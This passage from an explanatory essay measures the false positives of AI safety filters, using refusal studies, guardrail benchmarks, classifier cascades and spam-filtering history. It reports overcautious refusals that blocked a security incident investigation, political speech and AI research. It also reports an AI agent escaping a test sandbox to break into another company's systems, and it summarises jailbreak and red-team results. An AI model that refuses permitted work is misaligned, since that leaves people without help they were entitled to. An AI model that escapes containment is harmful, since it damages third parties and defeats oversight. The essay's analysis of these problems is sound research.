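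AI refusals are uneven too. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked 10 commercial models for material such as flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive rules. This suggests that critics of the most repressive governments get the least help, although the board sent its requests from Australia, so the test doesn't show what people inside those countries experience.

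Wrongful blocking can also affect some professions more than others. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it estimated that the limits on using the model for cutting-edge AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That is about one request in 3,300, but AI researchers presumably make most of those requests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work. People were also angry that Anthropic had weakened these answers without telling users. Anthropic soon made the limits visible and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

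By contrast, some wrongful blocks do users almost no harm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable, when asked "What is protein?" in the week of the release, handed the question to a less capable model. Any recent model can answer that. Counting this and a researcher's lost afternoon as one false positive each treats two very different losses as equal.

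### How people react when an AI refuses

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two AI models a question, then vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them to recognise refusals, and ran it on almost 50,000 of these contests. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won as little as 4% of the time. Technical refusals won 16% overall. Users disliked ethical refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, for instance about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

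These votes cover both wrongful and justified refusals. They may also exaggerate how much refusals annoy users, because a voter who sees a full answer next to a refusal knows exactly what was missing.

How a model refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate eight exchanges each. Participants played roles with harmless or malicious motives. For example, the person asking how to make fire without matches might be a camper or someone planning to destroy evidence. Each participant then saw one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a suggestion of something related, a partial answer or a full answer.

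People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were role-playing. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and suggestions fell between partial answers and flat refusals. Motive barely affected the ratings. Because people planning a crime are also happier with a full answer, user satisfaction can't be the only test of a guardrail.

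Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers, but the kind they tested is deliberately vague and never mentions that anything was left out. Some participants may have rated these answers well because they didn't notice the refusal. The ratings could therefore understate the harm, since a pharmacist who mistakes an incomplete answer for the whole answer won't look elsewhere for the rest. The participants were also acting out imaginary needs, so a refusal had no consequences for them outside the experiment.

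Explaining refusals seems to improve user satisfaction only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with AI responses, some correct, some false and, for most participants, some refusals. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons were about missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to safety refusals. Still, the result suggests that developers may not be able to make up for frequent blocking by explaining it.

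Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, though they recognised the false answers were less accurate. Someone who acts on a false answer about health or law may be worse off than someone who got no answer. Satisfaction scores therefore measure how people feel about a refusal, which can differ a lot from how much it harms them.

### Do refused users leave?

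Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behaviour instead, using the randomness of language models. A model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. In one case, two people asked Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech by gangsters. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev looked for such pairs in two large public collections of chatbot conversations and used statistical models to adjust for differences between the other prompts.

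The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4. For GPT-4o, a later model, the drop was 7.6 points on general traffic but only 2.9 on a collection with more risky prompts, so the effect depends partly on who the users are. Kireyev warns against applying these figures to other products, because many people in the two collections were enthusiasts and testers.

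In a simple comparison, users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The adjustment cut this gap to about 3 points, which could have been chance. The simple comparison overstates the effect of refusals because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does.

Even the adjusted figures don't show how many people gave up on what they were doing. Some users leave after a good answer because they have what they need. If 40 in 100 users leave satisfied after an answer and 45 in 100 leave without what they needed after a refusal, the measured effect is only 5 points, although 45 people gave up. A refusal can also harm users who stay. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Some of these users were probably trying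 to get around a justified refusal, and others were wasting time on a wrongful one.

Kireyev measured only whether a conversation continued, not whether the customer left for good. The paper cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure preceded about 45% of long-term departures, and three or fewer preceded 90%. This suggests that people who leave do so after only a few bad experiences. The figures don't show how likely a failure is to drive a customer away, because they leave out everyone who met a failure and came back.

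Some wrongly blocked users go to a competitor with looser rules. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates from Arena votes that strict refusals by proprietary models let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. When a user switches to one of these models, the developer loses the user, the user gets a worse answer, and the block may prevent little harm.

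### When the blocked user is a defender

False positives are especially harmful in security work, because defenders study the same malicious code that attackers write. In July 2026, an autonomous OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test of its hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety classifiers for the test. Hugging Face's team tried to reconstruct the attack with AI, but Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused much of the work, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"). Their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit much like using one. The team finished the investigation with another model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

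David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this loss the "safety penalty". Antipov says an analyst who needs to unscramble malicious code or trace an intruder may have to reword the request, switch tools or do the work by hand, and the delay matters during an attack. Attackers can avoid the problem by running a model with looser limits on their own computers. Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their work and plan accordingly.

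Neither case includes an estimate of the damage. Hugging Face completed its investigation, so its loss was a delay plus the work of setting up another model. A smaller organisation that lacked the staff or hardware to set one up might have had to go without the analysis. Bianco's advice to count refusals is useful to AI developers too, because professional customers can report which refusals interrupted urgent work, something developers usually can't tell from a chat log.

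### Working out a cost per false positive

A developer can combine this evidence by adding up four kinds of loss.

The first cost is the time a blocked user spends rewording the request, trying another tool or doing the job by hand, multiplied by what that time is worth. Logs record some of this time, and interviews can cover what happens after the user leaves.

The next cost comes from abandoned tasks. For each blocked request, it is the chance that the user gives up multiplied by what the task was worth to them. Kireyev's method is a starting point for estimating this and costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, but it requires a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt. A separate classifier that reads only the prompt will usually give the same result every time, so the developer could instead compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with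 users whose requests scored just below it.

When a user leaves, the developer loses the profit it would have earned from them. To estimate how likely a wrongful block is to make someone leave, the developer needs to follow users for weeks or months to see whether they come back. It also needs to count how many times the filter has blocked each user, since a fourth refusal may be more likely to drive someone away than a first.

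The last loss is defensive work that happens too late or not at all. To estimate it, the developer needs the probability that a block makes an attack, outbreak or other harm worse, and the size of the extra damage.

The following example uses invented figures for a general-purpose chatbot, with separate estimates for ordinary users and security professionals.

| Loss per false positive | Ordinary user | Security professional |
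|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes at $20 an hour: $1 | 20 minutes at $90 an hour: $30 |
| Abandoned task | 5% chance of losing $10: $0.50 | 10% chance of losing $200: $20 |
| Lost user | 0.2% chance of losing $100: $0.20 | 1% chance of losing $1,000: $10 |
| Defence not done | None | 1-in-1,000 chance of $100,000 in extra damage: $100 |
| Total | $1.70 | $160 |

If 95% of the people the filter wrongly blocks are ordinary users and 5% are security professionals, the average false positive costs about $9.60, and the professionals bear 83% of the total cost. The cost ratio λ in the threshold formula is this $9.60 divided by the estimated cost of a miss. If a miss costs $96,000, λ is 0.0001.

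The developer bears only the cost of lost users, about $0.69 per false positive, or 7% of the total. A company that considers only its own revenue will therefore make its filter much too strict, unless it also ignores most of the harm from misses.

The least certain number in the table is the chance that a block makes an attack worse. The average cost would fall to about $5 if that chance were 1 in 10,000 and rise to about $55 if it were 1 in 100. Security teams could narrow that range by recording what each refusal delayed and what happened next, but surveys of chatbot users can't narrow it.

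The average cost of a false positive also depends on the filter. If half of the people wrongly blocked by a cybersecurity filter are professionals, each of its false positives costs about $81 on the same assumptions, more than eight times the figure for the chatbot as a whole. A developer with several filters therefore needs a separate estimate for each one. When considering a change to a filter's threshold, the developer should estimate the cost of only the requests that the change would newly block or release, because the people who make them may differ from those the filter already blocks.

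## Measuring both error rates on realistic traffic

To estimate the total harm from a filter's errors, a developer has to know how many errors it makes as well as how much harm each one does. Most published guardrail scores are a poor guide to the number of errors because they come from test sets with a large share of harmful requests, whereas almost all requests to real AI systems are harmless.

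Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | about 50,000 |
| Allowed | 50 | about 99,949,000 |

Only 950 of about 50,950 flags are correct, or 1.9%. Before any flag, the odds that an exchange is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. The filter flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 1,900, to about 1 to 53. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

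Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. The filter makes about 50,050 mistakes in 100 million exchanges, so it is 99.95% accurate. A filter that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 mistakes and would be 99.999% accurate. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a probe-based guardrail, includes a real example. Two detectors judged a model's replies to test prompts, and most of the replies were safe. Both detectors were 98.73% accurate, but one had an F1 score of 0.54 and the other 0.26.

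The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the traffic as well as the filter. The filter in the table has a precision of 1.9%, but on a test set that was half harmful its precision would be 99.95%. A filter with low precision can still be worth using. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals, the 950 catches easily justify the 50,000 false positives. But when precision is this low, a single flag is weak evidence against the person who triggered it.

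A developer needs both error rates, since it is easy to make either one look good alone. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called QGuard that let through none of their attacks but also blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts.

Both rates also have to come from the same filter at the same threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported two results for Anthropic's early filters, but they came from different systems. Testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking one filter without finding a universal jailbreak, and that filter refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Later classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but these covered only chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues tested them with automated attacks. When they applied the improved method to the original, broader rules, the false positive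 rate was about 1.74%.

### Exchanges, conversations and sessions

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but someone working with an AI system all day might have 100 exchanges with it. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in the session would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100,

or about 4.9%. Roughly one session in 20 would include a wrongful block.

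The errors aren't independent. A person who asks one question about bacteria will probably ask several more, and a filter that misclassifies the first is likely to misclassify the others. Some filters also process the earlier conversation, so a suspicious phrase can keep affecting the score long after the user has changed the subject. Users whose requests are blocked often try again with similar wording, which can add false positives to the same session.

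This clustering lowers the number of sessions affected but makes those sessions much worse. Suppose 1% of sessions are about biology, and the filter wrongly flags 4% of the exchanges in them but only 0.01% of exchanges elsewhere. The average across all exchanges is still about 0.05%. About 2% of all sessions include a false positive, instead of 4.9%, but 98% of the biology sessions do. A developer can't work out the rate per session from the average rate per exchange, so has to count it directly.

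Mixing units can also make one filter look better than another. Cunningham and colleagues compared their newer filter's flag rate, 0.05% of queries, with the 0.38% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues had reported for an older filter. The newer figure is almost eight times lower, but if conversations averaged eight queries and the flags were spread evenly, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.4% of conversations, and the difference would disappear. The two filters also covered different weapons.

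Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design on production queries, which allows a fairer comparison. That version refused 0.073% of the queries. The newer filter refused about a third fewer, a much smaller improvement than the earlier comparison suggests.

### What the TREC Spam Track standardised

Spam researchers had a similar problem in the early 2000s. Each group tested its filter on its own mail and chose its own measure, so nobody could tell whose filter was better. From 2005 to 2007, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a Spam Track, coordinated by Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo, at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC).

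The track reported two error rates separately: the share of good mail that a filter marked as spam, and the share of spam that it marked as good. Unlike accuracy or precision, neither rate changes merely because a mailbox receives more spam. Someone with a different mix of mail can apply both rates to their own volumes if their good mail and spam resemble those in the test.

Filters also had to classify messages in the order they had arrived. The filter received the correct label after each message and could update itself before the next one, as if a user were correcting mistakes immediately. Later versions of the track delayed the corrections to make the test more realistic. Time order matters because spammers send many near-copies of the same message. If researchers split the mail at random, some copies end up in the training data and others in the test, and the filter gets credit for recognising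 spam it has already seen.

Each filter gave every message a score as well as a verdict, so the organisers could plot both error rates at every possible threshold as a curve. A single pair of rates can't show whether one filter is better than another or just stricter. If one filter loses less good mail but misses more spam than another, changing its threshold might reverse both results. The curves show which filter catches more spam for any given loss of good mail.

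Researchers often reduce a curve to the area under it, which equals the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random good one. This area depends mostly on thresholds that nobody would use. If a filter may lose at most 0.1% of good mail, only the first thousandth of the curve's width matters, and a filter with a larger area than another can still miss more spam in that range. TREC therefore also reported how much spam each filter missed when it lost 0.1% of good mail. Cunningham and colleagues likewise compared classifiers at a 0.1% refusal rate.

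In 2006, Wen-tau Yih, Joshua Goodman and Geoff Hulten of Microsoft Research applied this idea to training in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*. Standard training methods maximize the number of messages classified correctly or the average fit of the probabilities, so much of the training goes toward distinctions that have no effect at a strict threshold. The three researchers tried two remedies. The first gave good messages more weight than spam during training. The second trained a filter, used it to find the messages that scored near the strict end, and trained again on only those messages. Both methods reduced missed spam at the same low false positive rate.

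An AI developer can copy most of this, including the time order, by testing a filter on traffic that arrived after its training ended. The feedback is harder to copy because most of an AI filter's misses go unreported.

### What over-refusal test sets can show

Early chatbots often refused harmless questions that contained alarming words, and researchers built test sets to measure this. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts written by hand, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). They added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by answering everything. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a much larger set. They used language models to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked suspicious.

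Both sets consist of hard negatives, which are useful for finding out why a filter makes mistakes. Lek and colleagues ran several guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one to three words that often appear in attempts to hijack a model. A guard model called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The researchers' own model flagged none. Granite was apparently reacting to the words themselves, and its developers could try to fix that by training it on more harmless prompts that contain them.

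Hard negatives can't show how often a filter will wrongly block real users, because the test set's designers didn't try to match how common such requests are in real traffic. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of hard negatives and 0.04% of other harmless requests, and hard negatives make up one in 1,000 harmless requests, its overall false positive rate is about 0.05%. If they make up one in 20, as they might on a website for nurses or security analysts, the rate is about 0.54%. The developer has to estimate the share of hard negatives from its own traffic.

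A test of the whole system also counts refusals that the filter didn't cause. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, built a jailbreak detector for language models that refine a whole reply at once instead of writing it word by word. One such model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts in their test without the detector and 15.56% with it, so the detector added about 3.3 percentage points. On ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, the refusal rate with the detector averaged 0.74%.

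Popular test sets also become less informative as developers tune their filters to them. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that limited the increase in refusals on OR-Bench to 5 points. That was a reasonable use of the data, but OR-Bench was then no longer an independent test of the finished filter.

### How much the dataset changes the result

The same guard model can have very different false positive rates on different data. *PGuard* (2026) compares several guard models on four collections of requests that it counts as harmless. Alpaca consists of simple instructions, and WildChat of real conversations with a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model flagged:

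| Guard model | Alpaca | OR-Bench | XSTest | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 0.43 | 7.71 | 12.88 | 13.02 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.62 | 8.64 | 1.07 | 5.47 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.24 | 0.30 | 7.65 | 10.32 |

Qwen3Guard's rate is 30 times as high on WildChat as on Alpaca. Which model is better also depends on the over-refusal set, since WildGuard does well on XSTest and badly on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard does the opposite. A developer who used only one of these sets could easily choose the wrong model for its users.

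The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives lower rates for the same Qwen3Guard model in the same strict mode, which treats requests the model labels "controversial" as unsafe. The model flagged none of the questions in two mathematics sets and one programming set, and 0.50% of a set of general instructions. When it flagged only requests it labelled "unsafe", the rate on the general instructions fell to 0.09%.

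Qwen3Guard flagged real conversations from WildChat slightly more often than prompts designed to trick it, probably in part because WildChat isn't entirely harmless. Some of its users wanted violent or sexual material, and some of the flags on their requests were presumably correct. A WildChat rate therefore means little without knowing what the filter is meant to block. Anthropic's classifiers could refuse as little as 0.1% of WildChat conversations because they looked only for help with weapons, whereas Qwen3Guard covers a much wider range of harms.

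The flag rate also depends on whether the filter checks requests or replies. Qwen3Guard flagged 3.94% of WildChat when classifying replies, less than a third of its rate for requests. A dubious request often gets a harmless answer, so a filter that checks only the request has less information about whether the exchange is harmful.

Commercial filters vary just as much. For Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks to three cloud platforms in early 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters gave these results:

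| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 but only two more jailbreaks, and a difference of two could be due to chance. Of its 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions, so its 13.1% false positive rate depends heavily on how many mathematics questions Unit 42 included. The rate would probably be higher for a company running a homework helper and lower for a travel agency.

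Error rates on benchmarks are also often far higher than a large service could accept. *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guard models, describes PolyGuard-8B as achieving low rates of both errors on prompts, though it missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. On the 100 million exchanges in the earlier example, those rates would produce about 9.1 million false positives, and only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. Easy requests are more common in real traffic than in a safety benchmark, so the actual false positive rate would probably be lower, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

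### How much a production sample can show

The most direct way to measure false positives is to run the filter on a random sample of the service's own traffic. Sharma and colleagues did this with 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. The 0.38% figure comes from that sample and represents only 19 additional refusals.

With so few cases, chance matters a good deal. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is

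√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is about 0.087 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.21% to 0.55%. This is the approximation that Sharma and colleagues used for their error bars. A more exact method for small counts gives about 0.23% to 0.59%, or between 2,300 and 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because 0.38% is the difference between two refusal rates. If the model answered a few conversations with the classifiers that it had refused without them, more than 19 results changed.

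The average also hides differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as expected for a filter that targets chemical weapons. A sample of 5,000 conversations may include too few chemists to measure their refusal rate, so a developer who cares about them should sample their conversations separately.

Lower rates require much larger samples. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain 2.5 false positives on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its value, a developer would need about 96 false positives, which means checking roughly 190,000 exchanges. If many of the exchanges came from the same conversations, the developer would need even more, because errors within a conversation tend to occur together.

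When a test finds no errors in *n* tries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran several guardrails on encrypted prompts, and one of them, JBShield, blocked none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Its error rate on such prompts could therefore be up to about 0.3%. Another guardrail, Llama Guard 3, blocked 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%). A gap of that size could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the harder OR-Bench prompts caused more errors.

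Counting flags on all live traffic largely avoids the problem of sample size. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported comes from a silent run throughout December 2025. Because it includes correct flags, it is an upper limit on false positives per message. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, nearly all the flags are wrong and the limit is close to the true rate. If one request in 4,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of them, about half of the flags are correct.

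The limit applies only to the average message. The rate can be higher per session or for biologists. The limit also excludes refusals by the model itself. Because the filter ran silently, without blocking anyone, the count doesn't include the extra flags that blocked users would have caused by rewording and trying again.

A developer can estimate the false positive rate well from the flag rate by reviewing a random sample of the flags. In the example at the start, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 50,950 flags would find about 19 correct ones and could conclude that roughly 98% of all flags were false positives. This takes far less work than checking 190,000 random exchanges.

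Misses are much harder to measure. In the same example, the filter allowed 50 harmful exchanges among almost 100 million, or one in two million. A reviewer who read 10,000 random exchanges that the filter had allowed would almost certainly find none. Reviewing exchanges that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If all 50 misses were among the 100,000 highest-scoring exchanges that the filter allowed, a random 10,000 of those would include about five. But this method can't find harmful exchanges that scored very low, as well-disguised ones are likely to. Developers therefore estimate miss rates mostly from attacks that they or hired testers create, although real attackers may use different ones.

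### Deciding what counts as an error

All of these measurements require someone to judge which requests were harmful. In email, recipients can usually tell which of their own messages are spam, even when they disagree with each other about newsletters or political appeals.

No one can judge an AI request with the same authority. A microbiologist and a terrorist might ask how to grow the same bacterium in the same words, and a reviewer who reads only the conversation can't tell them apart. The asker knows their own purpose, but a terrorist would lie about it. So the reviewer can't be certain whether blocking the request was a mistake.

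Developers usually label requests according to written rules, because reviewers can agree more easily on whether an exchange contains something the rules forbid than on what the user intended. But the resulting error rates measure only how well the filter follows the rules, so a filter with a strict policy can have a low false positive rate while frustrating many honest users. Developers could show this problem by reporting flags separately for clearly harmful requests, clearly harmless ones, and those that depend on who is asking.

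Researchers also often use AI models to label examples. For one of its benchmarks, the *SingProbe Technical Report* had three models check each example and kept only those on which all three agreed. This removes many wrong labels, but also the ambiguous cases, where filters make many of their mistakes. The test in which two detectors had the same accuracy scored each detector against the majority answer of the other three. If three detectors made the same mistake, the test would count their answers as correct and the fourth detector's correct answer as wrong.

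Even a small rate of labelling errors can ruin a measurement when harm is this rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless exchanges harmful, and they read 10,000 exchanges that the filter allowed, they will report about 100 misses even though probably none is real. A developer who believed them might tighten the filter drastically for no reason.

TREC's organisers also needed labels for large collections of other people's mail. They ran several filters on the messages, had people examine the cases where the filters disagreed with the current labels, and repeated the process with the corrected labels. An AI developer can similarly have a second person check every apparent miss, which would remove most of the 100 false reports with little extra work. But the second reviewer sees the same text as the first, so they won't know any more about why the user made the request.

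## Arranging filters in stages and deciding what happens to a flagged request

Most large AI services run more than one filter, so how often the whole service blocks harmless requests depends on how the developer combines the filters, as well as on each filter's error rates. How much each false positive hurts depends on what the service does with a flagged request.

The simplest arrangement lets any one filter block a request. Suppose three filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and make their mistakes independently. A harmless request gets through only if all three pass it, and the probability of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%. The service blocks the other 2.97% of harmless requests, almost three times as many as one filter would. The figure would be 1% if the filters all flagged the same harmless requests and 3% if no two filters ever flagged the same one.

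The extra filters also catch more harm. If each catches 90% of harmful requests, again independently, the developer has these choices:

| Rule for blocking | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 1% | 90% |
| Any of three can block | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Requiring two filters to flag a request results in fewer wrongful refusals and less missed harm than using a single filter. The gain is smaller in practice because real filters often make mistakes on the same requests.

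Whether another filter is worth adding depends on what the existing ones miss. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones, and one miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives. A first filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests leaves five misses, which are as bad as 50,000 false positives. A second filter that blocks another 1% of harmless requests adds about 100,000 false positives, so it would do more harm than good even if it caught all five. If it blocked only another 0.05%, it would do more good than harm by catching more than a tenth of the harmful requests the first filter missed.

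### What seven layers cost

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured what happens when developers stack defences against jailbreaks. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023:

- a guard model;
- two probes, which read the model's activations at an early and a middle layer;
- two filters that look for unnatural text;
- a system prompt that primes the model to refuse;
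- an aggregator, which gives the model several slightly garbled copies of the request and takes a vote.

They set the probes and the text filters to block 1% of an outside collection of ordinary instructions. Then they counted how many harmless prompts went unanswered, out of 100 written as counterparts to harmful ones and 400 from the over-refusal set OR-Bench.

| Defence | Refused, matched prompts | Refused, OR-Bench |
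|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 8% | 16% |
| Either text filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

Every figure includes the model's own refusals, so the guard model added 18 percentage points on the matched prompts and the text filters added none.

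Combining the results of the separate tests would have underestimated how many prompts the full stack refused. Of the 100 matched prompts, 60 were refused by at least one defence tested alone. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change what the model reads instead of passing or blocking it. A garbled prompt and an instruction to be careful can together produce a refusal that neither would produce alone.

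They also calculated that independent refusals would have given 81%, close to the measured 83%, but that calculation counts the model's own 8% seven times. Counting it once gives about 68%, so interactions between the defences raised the rate more than the comparison suggests.

With no defence, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone cut that to 3%, and all seven defences together cut it to 2%, a difference that could be chance. Adding the other six defences to the guard model therefore gave almost no benefit against this attack, but it raised refusals of the matched prompts from 26% to 83%. Without the guard model, the six together still refused 82% of harmless prompts and let 57% of attacks succeed, while the best of the six alone let 65% succeed.

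There is still a case for layering filters, because one that fails against one attack may stop another. One of the text filters blocked none of the prompts from the main attack but every prompt from a cruder one. The test also used an old, weak model and deliberately difficult harmless prompts, so a commercial service shouldn't expect an 83% refusal rate. But any developer could make the mistake of testing each filter separately and assuming the results predict how the filters will behave together.

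### Adding up scores and escalating doubtful cases

Spam engineers found ways to use many weak clues without letting each one block mail on its own. SpamAssassin gives every rule a score, adds the scores of the rules a message matches, and marks the message as spam only if the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 5 points and a suspicious phrase is worth 2, the phrase alone isn't enough to mark a message as spam. Signs that a message is legitimate can subtract points.

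SpamBayes used two thresholds and labeled messages that scored between them "unsure," which left the difficult cases to a better judge, the user. An AI developer can't ask a suspected attacker to judge their own request, but it can pass difficult cases to a better classifier in an arrangement called a cascade.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a cascade whose first stage is a probe. The probe can only escalate an exchange to the second stage, not refuse it. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. This arrangement lets the first stage flag exchanges much more readily than a filter that blocks them. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, which would have mattered a great deal if its flags had been final.

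A cascade misses a harmful request if either stage passes it. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94% overall. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for escalating requests. In an earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the first stage escalated the vast majority of the attacks their own testers had written.

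In the final system, the second stage adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times those of a separate classifier, much as SpamAssassin adds scores. Suppose the probe gives a request log-odds of 2, an 88% chance of being harmful, while the classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The sum is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, so combining them added more information.

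Checking a reply while the model writes it creates another version of the stacking problem. The probe produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word), so a long reply creates hundreds of chances for a false positive, and a single flag stops the rest of the reply. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and used a similar running average in operation, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also trained the probe with a heavy penalty for confidently wrong scores at any point in a harmless reply.

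The cascade also made filtering far cheaper:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade, with two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per request as the larger one, but it read all the traffic, while the larger one read only about 10%. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per request, the first stage used an average of about a third of a unit and the second about a tenth, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe, which needs almost no compute, removed most of that total.

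Anthropic says its original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running its models, while the new system adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it protects. The final cascade refused about 14 more queries per 100,000 than the first cascade, but it cost one-eighth as much and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

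According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage selects conversations by topic. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that are. Topic can justify this closer check even though it is a poor reason to refuse someone.

### What email systems do with flagged mail

A mail system can do four things with a message its filter has flagged. It can refuse the message during delivery and return an error code, so the sender learns it didn't arrive. It can put the message in the recipient's junk folder. It can hold the message in quarantine, outside the mailbox, until the recipient or an administrator releases it. Or it can delete the message without telling anyone.

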